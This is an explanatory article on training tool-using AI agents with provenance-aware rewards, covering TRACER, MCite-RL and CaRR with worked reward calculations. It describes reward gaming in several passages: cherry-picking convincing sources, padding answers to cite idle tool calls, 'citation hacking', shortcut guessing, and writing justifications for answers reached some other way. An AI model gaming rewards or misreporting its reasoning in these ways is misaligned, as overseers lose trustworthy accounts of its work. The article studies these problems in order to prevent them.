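# Provenance-aware training of tool-using AI agents: rewarding the use of evidence and discouraging needless tool calls

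## How tool-using agents are trained, and why the right answer is a poor guide to the right steps

A tool-using AI agent is a language model, or a vision-language model that also takes images, which calls outside programs over several turns before it answers a question. These include web search, page readers, image croppers, text recognition and calculators. Developers usually train such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many questions, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the behaviour that led to right answers more likely. Provenance-aware training is a group of methods, most of them from 2025 and 2026, that add information about evidence to the training signal. They try to identify which tool results supported the answer, whether the agent relied on them, and which calls it could have left out.

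*TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about a photograph that asks when one of the manufacturers shown first entered motorcycle racing. A model without tools got the year wrong. An agent with tools made three calls. An image-description tool identified the manufacturer, a text-recognition tool read the lettering in the picture, and a web search returned the date. The agent's answer was right, but no sentence in it used the recognised text. A later version of the agent skipped the text-recognition call and still got the year right.

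A run (papers also say trajectory or rollout) is one complete attempt like this, with all its reasoning, tool calls, results and the answer. An observation is whatever a tool returns, and a redundant call is one whose observation adds nothing to the answer. *Self-Credit* (2026) gives the usual formal description of a run as a series of turns, each with some reasoning, an action and an observation, followed by a final turn with the answer. The whole run earns a single reward of either 1 or 0.

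### From human preferences to exact matching

The model only produces text. When it writes a tool call in the agreed format, the surrounding software runs the tool and inserts the result into the text, and the model continues. In *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*, Lambert describes the usual order of training as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. During supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example runs, which teaches it the tool-call format and how to choose tools.

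*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) was an early system of this kind that made evidence part of the training signal. It trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. Nakano and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 6,000 human demonstrations, then collected about 21,500 comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers, and trained a reward model to predict those choices. Each answer included passages the model had quoted while browsing, because a labeler can judge whether a source supports a claim much more easily than whether the claim is true. People preferred the best model's answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time. That model generated 64 answers to each question and used the one the reward model scored highest; adding reinforcement learning helped little. Nakano and colleagues pointed out that the procedure rewarded passages labelers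 would find convincing, which gave the model an incentive to cherry-pick.

Human comparisons are expensive, so the field moved to rewards that a program can compute. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which reduced the computation needed for reinforcement learning by dropping the second model that older methods train alongside the first. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained models to search with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct and not on the queries, the passages or how the model uses them. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the reference string. *ReSearch* (2025) also trained models to search, using GRPO and giving them no reasoning steps to imitate.

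This reward worked well, which is the best argument for not changing it. Across seven question-answering datasets, Jin and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.431, against 0.304 for the standard approach of retrieving passages once before answering, a relative gain of 41%. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 20%. Jin and colleagues deliberately avoided learned reward models, which need more compute, and worried that a model under heavy training would be sensitive to them. Where exact matching is too strict, later work often uses a judge model, a language model that grades answers and sometimes also citations or individual steps.

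The text of a run mixes the model's words with words from web pages. Jin and colleagues excluded the retrieved words from the training update, so training acts on the model's calls and reasoning but not on the observations. Without this masking, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 0.431 to 0.343.

They also found that the model searched more often as training went on. Accuracy rose over the same period, so some of the extra searches presumably helped, but the outcome reward doesn't show which ones.

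### What GRPO does with one number per run

GRPO samples several runs for the same question and scores each against the others. The score, or advantage, determines how strongly training makes a piece of text more or less likely:

advantage = (reward of the run − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If the agent makes eight attempts at the photograph question and gets three right, the rewards are three ones and five zeros. Their mean is 0.375 and their population standard deviation is about 0.48. A correct run gets a score of (1 − 0.375) / 0.48, or about +1.29, and a wrong run gets about −0.77. In the outcome version of GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* defines it, every token (word fragment) the model wrote in a run gets that run's score. In a correct run, the search that found the date gets +1.29, and so does the text-recognition call that found nothing useful. In a wrong run,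 a good search gets the same −0.77 as the misreading that followed it.

GRPO gives no consistent push, up or down, to a call that has no connection with success, so nothing trains the call out. If the text-recognition call appears in all eight runs, the three pushes of +1.29 from correct runs and the five of −0.77 from wrong ones cancel (leaving aside adjustments for run length). In a small group, though, chance can produce a large net push. If the call appears in all three correct runs and only two of the wrong ones, its net push is about +2.3, even though it did not help. When all eight runs are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so no step gets any push.

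An obvious fix is to reward good steps with a bonus. Suppose the trainer adds 0.2 to a run's reward for each useful call. The numbers below are for an invented group of runs, with the same three successes as before.

| Run | Useful calls | Text-recognition call | Answer | Advantage, outcome only | Total with bonus | Advantage with bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | description, search | yes | right | +1.29 | 1.4 | +1.51 |
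| 2 | description, search | no | right | +1.29 | 1.4 | +1.51 |
| 3 | none, a lucky guess | no | right | +1.29 | 1.0 | +0.76 |
| 4 to 8 | description | no | wrong | −0.77 | 0.2 | −0.76 |

The bonus usefully separates the lucky guess from the runs that found evidence, but every call within a run still gets the same advantage because GRPO uses only the run's total reward. The idle call in run 1 now gets +1.51, more than before, because two other calls in that run earned a bonus. The image description in runs 4 to 8 was useful but still gets −0.76. *MatchTIR* (Qu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) identifies this shared advantage as a general fault of methods that sum step rewards into one total for the run, even though the step rewards make the reward denser.

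To avoid this problem, training must keep the step scores separate until it computes the advantage. Qu and colleagues do this by comparing the rewards from each turn onward with those of the other runs at the same turn, then adding the result to the run-wide advantage. *DeepSeekMath* already contained a per-step variant, in which a separate model scores each reasoning step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step and all later ones. The algorithm can therefore accept step-level scores, but it is hard to get scores that are trustworthy.

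Jin and colleagues used PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, as their default and found it more stable over long training. PPO trains a second model to predict the eventual reward from any point in the run, so its advantages can differ from token to token. But the second model learns from the same final rewards, and nothing in its training requires it to distinguish evidence from coincidence.

### The credit-assignment problem

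Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which steps of a run deserve praise or blame for its result, and it is much older than language models. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys 69 papers on it from January 2024 to July 2026, 56 of which propose credit-assignment methods for training language models. *TRACE* (2026), a method unrelated to TRACER, notes that the final reward supervises a long sequence of very different decisions without identifying which turns made the answer more or less likely.

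Length is part of the problem. In Zhang's figures, a grade-school mathematics problem takes one turn and 200 to 800 tokens, while repairing a fault in real software takes 20 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. Lambert reports that a single training run of Kimi K3, an open model from July 2026, can span thousands of tool calls. A single score spread over so many decisions gives very little information about each one. Zhang at one point estimates that the signal for each action is roughly a hundred times worse in a 100-turn run than in a single turn, but later gives the safer view that no universal multiplier by length exists.

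Individual steps are also hard to check. A line of algebra is right or wrong when the model writes it, whereas the value of a search query depends on what comes back. Qu and colleagues score calls by comparing them with a reference list of correct ones, which suits tools with fixed names and parameters. They concede that open search has no single correct list, because many queries may be equally good. The direct alternative is to return to the moment before a step, try something else, and compare the results. This is fairly easy with pure text, but with live tools a page may have changed or a request may time out, so the second attempt may not start from the same place.

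Evidence is harder to check when observations come in different forms. Yu and colleagues list image regions, recognised text, retrieved snippets, visual descriptions, object counts and computed values among the possible evidence for a claim. A program can find a quoted sentence on a web page by string search, but a person or a judge model has to look at an image region. Recognised text can match a quotation perfectly and still be a misreading of the picture. A calculator's output is exact, but it supports a claim only if the inputs, which came from earlier observations, were right.

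In a long run, the history can outgrow the text that the model can take in at once. The software then has to shorten it, often to a summary, which may no longer show which page a fact came from. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, argue that run-wide credit then reinforces redundant searches and incidental reasoning along with the useful steps. Their agent keeps a short note on every turn, numbered by source, and selects which notes to carry forward. Training gives positive credit only to the selected turns, the notes and selections themselves, and the final stretch of the run. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions, this method reached 43.4% accuracy, compared with 28.9% for plain GRPO and 36.1% for a rival that used rolling summaries. The comparison with plain GRPO changes the agent's memory as well as the credit rule, so it does not show how much the credit rule contributed.

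### Support, use and need

"Did this step help?" runs together several questions with different answers.

An observation supports a claim if the claim follows from it, whether or not the model relied on it. Anyone can check this by comparing the two. A model uses an observation if changing the observation would change the model's conclusion. Reading alone can't show this, so someone has to alter the observation and let the model continue. A call is needed if the agent could not have reached the answer just as well without it. Checking this requires a comparison with runs, or versions of the same run, that leave the call out.

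The photograph question shows that whether a tool result supports the answer, whether the model used it, and whether the call was necessary are separate questions. Suppose the model already knew the year from its original training, searched anyway, and cited a page with the right date. The page supports the answer, but the model may not have used it, since it might have given the same year if the page had shown a different one. Now suppose the search returned a page about another company with a similar name, and the model copied the year from there. The model used that page even though it has no information about the manufacturer in the picture. Finally, suppose the image description had already supplied the maker's name when the text-recognition tool read it correctly. A wrong reading might have misled the model, so the model was using the result even though the call was unnecessary.

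In their survey of agent records, *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish support from influence. A tool output can affect a decision without justifying it, and a false item in memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. Yu and colleagues accept the same limit on their own method, since checking that cited evidence supports a sentence does not prove that the model used that evidence internally. In their example, no sentence cites the recognised text. This is good evidence that the answer did not require the text, but the model may still have used it to confirm the manufacturer's name.

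Whether a tool call was needed is usually judged in hindsight. Zhang separates poor decisions from sensible exploration that happened to find nothing. A search that comes back empty adds nothing to the answer, but the agent could not have known that beforehand, and training that punishes every such search may produce an agent that stops looking too soon. It is better to penalize calls that fetch what the agent already has than calls that find nothing.

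An outcome reward tests none of the three. Yu and colleagues note that a correct answer can come from faithful tool use, memory, a lucky guess or ungrounded inference.

### Records for the people who check

The same gap matters outside training. Wang and colleagues argue that a correct answer does not show a reviewer which evidence supported its claims or whether the tool calls were justified. Lambert mentions that one run may make 2 tool calls and another 200. Even with a full log of the longer run, a reviewer would have to search 200 observations for the ones that support a three-sentence answer. A provenance record is a machine-readable statement of which observation supports which claim and how. With one, the reviewer only has to open the few observations it names and can easily spot a sentence that has no support.

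Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, extend the argument to agents that act as well as answer. When several companies supply the model, the tools and the platform, each part may pass its own safety review while the combination does harm, and each company can then blame another. They propose measuring a party's contribution as the probability of the harm in the run as it happened, minus its probability with that party's decisions removed or neutralised. Like the test for use, this changes one thing and checks what follows. They call such provenance the only viable basis for assigning responsibility, but their evidence does not support so strong a claim. Their experiments, which they describe as preliminary, indicate that causal contributions can be estimated while a run is still in progress. A list of citations under an answer would not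 provide such estimates, because it shows only which sources support the answer.

Records can also mislead. Nakano and colleagues warned in 2021 that citations make an answer look more authoritative and may lead people to rely on it too much. Yu and colleagues see a similar danger when the checks behind a provenance record are imperfect, and recommend keeping the original run so an auditor can go back to it.

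## TRACER: tying each sentence of an answer to a tool result

TRACER, the system from the photograph example, trains an agent to write a provenance record for every sentence of its answer. A verifier checks these records, and the agent gets no reward for a right answer if any record fails. Yu and colleagues designed the method for questions about images. Their agent can describe the whole image or a region of it, recognise text, locate and count objects, search the web and use a calculator.

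### The provenance record

Each record names a tool turn, an evidence unit and a relation. The tool turn is one particular call. The evidence unit is the piece of that call's result that backs the sentence, copied word for word. The relation describes how the evidence backs the sentence, and takes one of these values:

- Quotation: the sentence repeats what the tool returned. Text recognition returns "Yamaha", and the sentence reports that the visible text reads "Yamaha".
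- Compression: the sentence shortens a longer result without adding any reasoning, for example by reducing a detailed image description to "a Yamaha-branded motorcycle".
- Inference: the sentence follows from combining, comparing or calculating. The image identifies the manufacturer, a search gives its first racing date, and the sentence answers the question.

The relation also determines how hard a record is to check. A string search is enough to check most quotations, but checking an inference requires redoing the reasoning.

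Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had already used these three relations in *TROVE*, which asked models to trace each sentence of a finished text back to its source documents. They also used a fourth relation, "others", for cases such as contradiction. GPT-4o proposed the labels, and eight graduate students spent about 510 hours reviewing them for some 5,200 sentences. Agreement between annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 at chance level, 1 when everyone agrees), was 0.60 to 0.74 for the choice of source sentences but only 0.49 to 0.62 for the relation. Careful annotators often disagree about whether a sentence compresses its source or infers something from it, which matters for a reward that depends on the label.

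In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model write the records while it wrote the answer. They dropped the category "others" because it was rare and too vague to train on. After supervised fine-tuning they applied GRPO, with a reward that added the answer's similarity to a reference text and the accuracy of its records. They measured record accuracy by F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's records that are correct) with recall (the share of the reference records that the model found). Their 8-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 51.2%, against 44.6% for the best of 14 other models. F1 was already 50.5% after fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning added only 0.7 points. When they rewarded only the records, F1 rose to 60.3%, but the answers' overlap with the reference text fell by more than 40%. All the models did much worse on inference than on quotation.

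In both of these projects, someone else had already chosen the documents. TRACER's agent fetches its own evidence, so each record points to a call the agent decided to make, and the trainer can use the record to assign credit. *LEDGERMIND* describes a related design for visual questions, in which tool outputs go into a ledger and later claims may cite only its active entries.

### From records to a reward

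The verifier starts with the format. The output must be valid JSON (a standard text format that programs can read), and every sentence needs a number and at least one record. Each record then has to pass three checks:

1. The cited call took place.
2. The quoted evidence really comes from that call's result.
3. The evidence supports the sentence in the way the relation claims.

A record that fails any check is invalid. From these results the trainer computes three numbers. The answer reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The traceability gate is 1 if the format and every single record pass, and 0 otherwise. The citation-efficiency ratio is the number of calls cited in at least one valid record, divided by the number of calls made. The total is a product:

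reward = answer × gate × (base weight + efficiency weight × citation-efficiency ratio)

The table calculates this for four invented runs. The first set of weights is illustrative and gives a perfect run a score of exactly 1. Yu and colleagues used the second set, which doubles the weight of efficiency relative to the base.

| Run | Answer | Records | Calls cited | Reward with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Reward with weights 1.0 and 0.5 |
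| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | right | all valid | 2 of 4 | 0.9 | 1.25 |
| B | right | all valid | 4 of 4 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| C | right | one invalid | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | wrong | all valid | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 |

Because TRACER multiplies the terms of its reward, a fabricated record reduces the reward to zero, however good the rest of the answer is. Under GenProve's sum, a model can make up for slightly worse records with better text.

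The product is still one number per run, so it alone would not solve the problem of shared advantages. TRACER therefore adds a local credit for each tool turn. A call gets a credit of 1 if at least one valid record cites it and the run is both correct and fully traceable. Otherwise it gets 0. Further citations of the same call add nothing. Before comparing the run with the rest of its group, the trainer multiplies the credit by 0.3 and adds it to the run's reward, but only for the tokens that wrote that call.

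Suppose a group of eight contains run A, two copies of run B and five wrong answers. The formula does not fully specify which values go into the group average. If each value is normalized using the mean and standard deviation of the eight run rewards, the two cited calls in run A get an advantage of about +1.48 and its two idle calls about +1.04. The calls in run B get +1.84, and everything in the failed runs gets −0.77. The local credit separates cited calls from idle ones, but training still clearly reinforces the idle calls because they belong to a successful run.

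The method works best when the whole group succeeds. With seven copies of run B and one run A, the idle calls get −2.65 and the cited calls in the same run get +0.98. Without local credit, the cited calls would also have got −2.65. Such groups were probably not the usual case in training, because Yu and colleagues selected questions on which the agent's attempts varied widely between right and wrong.

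### TRACE-BENCH

To train and test the agent, Yu and colleagues built TRACE-BENCH, a set of runs that already had records, from the 23,655 image questions in *ToolVQA* (Yin, Lei and Liu, 2025). A version of GPT-4o had produced those questions. It was given an image, called tools one after another, and then wrote a question and answer to fit the results. The 21,105 training questions came straight from this process, and human checkers judged 90.8% of a sample to be accurate. People re-annotated the other 2,550 questions, which form the test set. Raters judged about 87.5% of the tool calls in a sample to be necessary.

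The original runs do not identify which result supports which claim. Yu and colleagues gave a vision-language model the question, the run and the correct answer, and had it write a short response with a record for each sentence. They then filtered the output in three stages. First, they removed responses with a wrong conclusion or a faulty format. Second, they deleted or masked each cited piece of evidence without changing the rest of the run, and had a verifier re-evaluate the answer and its records. If the verifier's evaluation stayed the same, they discarded the example. Third, they had a judge model check the remaining records against the tool results.

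They kept 14,183 runs, or 60%, and split them into 10,470 for training, 1,163 for validation and the original 2,550 for testing. The test set lost no runs, so all the discarded ones must have come from the machine-made part, of which about 55% was kept.

The evidence-removal stage tests whether the verifier depends on the evidence, so it doesn't show whether the trained agent does. It also tends to filter out examples in which the agent confirmed a fact twice, because deleting one of two tool results that both establish the fact changes nothing. The remaining examples contain few cases of double-checking, which may partly explain why an agent trained to imitate them later makes fewer calls, though nobody has tested this.

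The finished answers are short, averaging 2.4 sentences and 2.56 records. Two thirds of the records are quotations, 23% are inferences and 10.5% are compressions, so high average scores depend heavily on quotation, the easiest relation. All seven tools return text, numbers or coordinates. A record for a visual fact therefore usually points to an automatic description of the picture, and the record checks do not use the picture itself. If the description names the wrong manufacturer, a sentence that quotes it will pass these checks. The check on the final answer will catch many such errors, but only those that affect the answer.

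The published prompts are also inconsistent about how to number tool calls. The generator's instructions number a call by its position in the run, so if the third call is the first Google search, it is "GoogleSearch_3". The verifier's instructions count only calls to the same tool, which would make it "GoogleSearch_1". A verifier that followed its instructions strictly would have rejected correct records. Since most records passed, either the prompts in use were different or the verifier did not enforce the numbering.

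### What each stage of training added

The main experiment starts from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. In the table, "Traceable" is the share of answers for which a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted every record. Record F1 measures how closely the records match the reference records in the test set.

| Stage | Accuracy | Tool calls | Failed calls | Traceable | Record F1 |
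| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tools | 23.52% | none | none | n/a | n/a |
| Tools, no training | 26.62% | 5,580 | 3,730 | n/a | n/a |
| Fine-tuned on tool runs | 70.94% | 4,949 | 590 | n/a | n/a |
| Fine-tuned with provenance | 73.56% | 4,034 | 654 | 77.53% | 70.70% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.23% | 3,486 | 573 | 93.61% | 90.52% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on tool runs accounts for 44 of the 52 points gained over the untrained model with tools. Including provenance in the fine-tuning added 2.6 points, about twice the sampling error of the difference on a test of this size. Reinforcement learning added another 4.7 points, well above the sampling error.

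Yu and colleagues also gave each model a finished tool run and had it answer without making further calls. Accuracy was 84.39% after tool fine-tuning and 93.29% after provenance fine-tuning. This is a stronger case for provenance fine-tuning than overall accuracy, which rose much less. Practice at writing records seems to have made the model considerably better at reading evidence it already had.

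The final model made 30% fewer tool calls than the model after tool fine-tuning. Provenance fine-tuning removed 915 calls and reinforcement learning removed 548, so imitating annotated runs accounted for more of the reduction than the efficiency reward did.

Yu and colleagues emphasise a lead of 23.80 points over Gemini 2.5 Pro with tools, the best closed model in their comparison. This lead is weak evidence for provenance, because the 8-billion-parameter model was already 16.5 points ahead of Gemini after plain tool fine-tuning. The closed models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also old and had no training on this task. The accuracy and call counts for GPT-4o and Claude are identical to those Yin and colleagues published in 2025, so they look carried over. Claude's figures with tools match the earlier results for a setup with direct access to the image, except for the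 score for summarising a finished run. That score (75.52%) matches the setup without direct image access, whereas the score with images was 46.06%.

### Removing one reward at a time

A better test of the provenance rewards is to leave one of them out and train again:

| Version | Accuracy | Tool calls | Traceable | Record precision | Record recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 73.56% | 4,034 | 77.53% | 68.42% | 73.15% |
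| All rewards | 78.23% | 3,486 | 93.61% | 89.24% | 91.85% |
| Without citation efficiency | 75.13% | 4,251 | 87.28% | 74.20% | 85.12% |
| Without the traceability reward | 74.58% | 3,839 | 91.67% | 82.15% | 83.40% |

Accuracy drops by 3.1 points without the efficiency reward and by 3.7 without the traceability reward. Either version is only slightly better than the model before reinforcement learning, so most of the gain in accuracy depends on using both rewards.

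Oddly, traceability fell further when the trainer stopped rewarding efficiency (to 87.28%) than when it stopped rewarding traceability itself (to 91.67%). The formulas may explain this. The efficiency ratio counts a call only if a valid record cites it, so this term rewards valid records even without the gate. Removing the efficiency term leaves the local credit, which rewards every cited call without penalizing additional ones. The agent then made more calls than it had before reinforcement learning, and its record precision was the lowest of the three trained versions. More records per answer would also mean more chances for one to fail. Yu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and noise in the judge could account for some of the gap.

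Neither the main results nor the appendix includes a version trained by reinforcement learning with a reward only for right answers, or a version without local credit. The first would show how much of the 4.7-point gain ordinary reinforcement learning would have produced. The second would show whether local credit, which is assigned per tool turn, adds anything to the run-level reward. Leaving out the second is a serious gap because local credit is the part of TRACER that directly addresses the credit-assignment problem.

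### Failed runs, long answers and idle calls

TRACER gives a run no reward and no local credit if its answer is wrong or even one of its records is bad, so training still discourages good searches in those runs. *STAMP* (2026), by contrast, gives credit for retrieved evidence whatever the outcome of the run.

The all-or-nothing gate is also harder to pass for longer answers. If each record independently has a 95% chance of being valid, an answer with 2.56 records, the average in TRACE-BENCH, passes about 88% of the time, while one with 20 records passes about 36% of the time. Assuming the answers had the average number of records, the final traceability of 93.61% implies that about 97.5% of individual records were valid. At that rate, 60% of 20-record answers would pass. Before reinforcement learning, the implied rate is about 90.5%, and only 14% would pass. Most good long reports would therefore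 earn zero at that stage, when the agent has the most to learn from them. Mistakes by the judge would lower the pass rate further. If it wrongly rejects one valid record in 50, a third of flawless 20-record answers fail.

The gate is a reasonable choice for short answers because it removes any reward for inventing a source. A research report with dozens of claims would probably need a score that falls gradually, such as Wei and colleagues' average over sentences.

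The efficiency ratio is meant to encourage an agent to drop idle calls, but the agent can also raise it by citing them. In the photograph example, the agent could add a sentence reporting the text in the picture and cite the text-recognition call. The sentence would be true and its record valid, so the ratio would rise from two thirds to one and the idle call would earn local credit. No check tests whether the sentence helps answer the question. This is an inference from the formula, and Yu and colleagues do not report that it happened. Their results suggest that it was not common, because padding would lower record precision by adding records that are missing from the reference set, and record precision went up.

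Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) guard against a similar trick in *To Answer or to Abstain*. They train a search agent with a reward for citing all the documents that an answer needs. To stop the agent from citing everything it retrieved, which they call "citation hacking", they have the judge look for redundant and irrelevant citations and subtract a penalty. A similar term would close most of TRACER's loophole, but it would mean relying on the judge for one more decision.

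The ratio also counts every uncited call as waste, even a sensible search that found nothing. An answer given without tools can never earn a reward, because each sentence needs a record and each record needs a call. An agent that already knows the answer, or can see it plainly in the image, still has to call a tool to earn the reward. TRACER discourages unused calls but doesn't test whether a cited call was needed.

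All of this evidence comes from very short runs. The final model made 1.37 calls per question, or 1.14 excluding failed calls. The experiments did not test agents that make dozens or hundreds of calls, which face a different problem.

The low call count also makes the record scores surprising. The final model recovered 92% of the reference records while making fewer than half as many calls as the runs in TRACE-BENCH, which average 2.85 calls and 2.57 records. This is possible, since several records can cite the same call. But Yu and colleagues may have scored the records on stored runs, as they did when they tested how well each model could answer from a finished run. If so, the scores measure how well the model annotates a run it was given, and are weaker evidence about the runs it makes itself.

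As Yu and colleagues acknowledge, a valid record shows that a tool result supports a sentence, but not that the agent used that result. Wang and colleagues make the more general point that different runs can share the same map of claims and evidence, so the map alone doesn't show how the agent reached its answer. This is a particular concern with TRACE-BENCH because the model that wrote the training examples was given the correct answer and composed a justification to match. An agent that imitates those examples may learn to justify an answer it reached some other way. Only a test of whether the agent used the evidence could settle this, and *Proof-of-Use* (2025) builds one into training.

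### Citing a region of the image

*MCite-RL* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ties each answer to a region of the page image. Its agent answers questions about document pages, such as screenshots of long Wikipedia articles. It searches for the right page, crops it several times to zoom in, and then gives an answer with a box around the evidence. The training data include a correct box for each question, so a program can score the agent's box by geometry, without a judge model.

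The reward scores the final box by the area it shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two cover together. This score drops if the agent's box is too large, too small or in the wrong place. The last crop is scored by how much of the correct box it contains, so that the agent doesn't cut away the evidence while zooming in. The total is a weighted sum: 0.40 for the answer, 0.35 for the final box, 0.15 for finding the right page early and 0.10 for the crop. A wrong answer with a perfect box can still get 0.60, whereas TRACER would give it zero.

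Zhao and colleagues ran the comparison that TRACER lacks. On Wiki-VISA, a test of 500 questions, their 7-billion-parameter model reached 60.00% accuracy with all rewards and 54.20% without the citation rewards. The average overlap of the final box was 36.05% with them and 20.56% without. The difference in accuracy is 29 questions, a little under two standard errors if the scores are independent. Removing the reward for finding the page lowered accuracy almost as much, as did removing the format rule, so this result alone is weak evidence about citations. But the gain also appeared on two other document collections, and with a 3-billion-parameter model on all three, ranging from 2.5 to 5.8 points across the six comparisons. That is fair evidence that rewarding citations can improve answers as well as make them easier to check.

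The two aims still conflict to some extent. When Zhao and colleagues removed the reward for right answers, the overlap rose to 41.65% and accuracy fell to 53.20%. When they removed the reward for the final box but kept the one for the crop, overlap fell to 13.15%, because a very large crop always contains the evidence.

A box in roughly the right place may also fail to support the answer. A judge model rated the cited regions on Wiki-VISA as directly and sufficiently supporting the answer in 44.80% of cases, up from 22.80% without the citation rewards. The method requires someone to mark the correct region in advance, which is feasible for a fixed collection of pages but not for open-web search, where nobody knows which page the agent will find.

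## CaRR: rewarding a complete chain of cited facts

TRACER and MCite-RL check the evidence for what an agent wrote, but not what it left out. An agent that ignores most of a question can still earn full reward if its short answer is right and well sourced. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) introduces citation-aware rubric rewards (CaRR), which measure how many of the question's conditions the answer covers with cited evidence.

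### Right answers by shortcut

The questions in this work are long chains of clues. One starts with a charity that supports three health organisations, including a hospital in a former capital known for its stone buildings. The city's bus depot leads to a major highway, and a scenic stretch of that highway later became a separate road. The agent must find out who took over the road in the early 1970s.

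An agent trained with GRPO on outcomes alone gave the right answer, the St. Lawrence Parks Commission, after finding the Thousand Islands Parkway in Ontario. In its reasoning, it considered Ottawa and St. Paul, then moved on without identifying the city. An outcome reward gives this run a score of 1, the same as a run that identifies Kingston and confirms every clue.

The same habit failed on a harder question. The agent had to give the nationality of a journalist who had researched a novel with a spy's help. It didn't find the spy, settled on the American novelist David Ignatius and answered "American". The journalist was Australian. If he had been American, an outcome reward would have reinforced the guess.

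*K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test of web search in Korean contexts, uses the term "candidate capture" for committing to a plausible entity before checking all the conditions. This isn't always a mistake, because part of a question may already single out the answer, as Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *FORT-Searcher*. If only one road fits the clues about the river and the transfer, evidence for those clues is enough to establish the answer, and identifying the hospital adds nothing. CaRR still rewards the agent for identifying the hospital. The best reason to do so is that an agent often can't tell in advance which clues are enough.

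### From a question to a score

Before training, a language model splits each question into single-hop statements, each of which states one fact. Placeholders stand for the hidden entities, meaning the people, places and things that the question describes without naming. A simplified version of the road question gives five statements:

1. Organisation A (the answer) took over road B in the early 1970s.
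2. Road B was once part of highway C.
3. Bus depot D gives access to highway C.
4. Bus depot D is in city E.
5. Hospital F is in city E.

After each run, three checks decide which statements count:

- Names: a judge model reads the final response and notes the name it gives for each placeholder. A statement fails if any of its entities has no name.
- Citations: a program collects what the agent saw of the pages it cites, including search snippets and opened text. The judge decides whether this material fully supports the statement with the names filled in.
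- Connection: a program links each entity to the supported statements that mention it, then follows the links outward from the answer. Only the statements it reaches count.

The score is the share of statements that pass all three. The shortcut answer names the commission, the parkway and the highway, so it covers statements 1 and 2 and scores 0.4. If it also named Kingston and the hospital, with a good source, statement 5 would have support, but the score would stay at 0.4 because without the depot nothing would link the city to the road. A run that names everything except the hospital scores 0.8.

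The connection check stops an agent from earning points with entities that happen to fit a statement but have nothing to do with the answer. To further guard against gaming, the program reads at most 20 cited addresses, so an agent can't gain by citing everything it has seen. The agents later cited only about four pages per answer.

CaRR checks citations less strictly than TRACER. Its judge pools all the cited pages, so a statement can pass even if the citation beside it points to the wrong page. But CaRR needs no answer key for the intermediate entities, because it checks their names against the cited pages rather than against the entities used to build the question.

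### The C-GRPO reward

Zhang and colleagues combine this score with the outcome reward and call the result C-GRPO:

reward = (1 − w) × outcome + w × outcome × (score / best score in the group)

They set the weight w to 0.3. If the shortcut run scores 0.4 and the best run in its group scores 0.8, the ratio is 0.5, and a right answer earns the shortcut run 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. A run with a wrong answer earns 0, however well it covers the question.

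How much this discourages the shortcut depends on the other runs in the group. If two of eight runs are thorough and earn 1, one takes the shortcut and earns 0.85, and five are wrong and earn 0, the thorough runs get an advantage of about +1.39 and the shortcut run gets about +1.07. Training therefore still strongly reinforces the shortcut. If all eight runs are right and only one takes the shortcut, that run gets −2.65 and the others get +0.38. Under plain GRPO, the second group would provide no training signal because all eight runs would earn the same reward.

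*Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces an earlier method, E-GRPO, which makes the opposite choice and gives partial reward to wrong runs. Every right run gets a reward of 1. A wrong run gets up to 0.3, depending on how many of the entities used to build the question appear by name in its reasoning. A run that finds the right actor and film but names the wrong director therefore gets a higher reward than one that finds nothing, and the agent can learn even from a group of runs with no right answers.

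Zhang and colleagues argue that such rewards can mislead training. Suppose two wrong runs receive a reward of 0.3 each and the other six runs exceed the length limit and receive 0. The two wrong runs get an advantage of about +1.73, so training makes their behaviour more likely, including whatever led to the wrong answer. When they extended their own score to wrong runs, a 4-billion-parameter agent fell from 17.5% to 13.3% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. The agent had scored 14.1% before any reinforcement learning.

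### Results with the DeepDive questions

The main experiments use DeepDive, a set of synthetic questions that its makers built by walking through a knowledge graph and obscuring the names. The agents are two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. Both first imitated 832 good runs by a stronger model, GLM-4.6, and then trained on 2,234 questions with GRPO, E-GRPO or C-GRPO. Runs in training could hold up to 64,000 tokens. For testing, Zhang and colleagues used both that limit and one of 128,000. The 30-billion-parameter agent had these accuracies on BrowseComp:

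| Training | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned only | 12.2% | 20.5% |
| GRPO | 16.0% | 18.9% |
| E-GRPO | 13.1% | 18.5% |
| C-GRPO | 17.9% | 24.8% |

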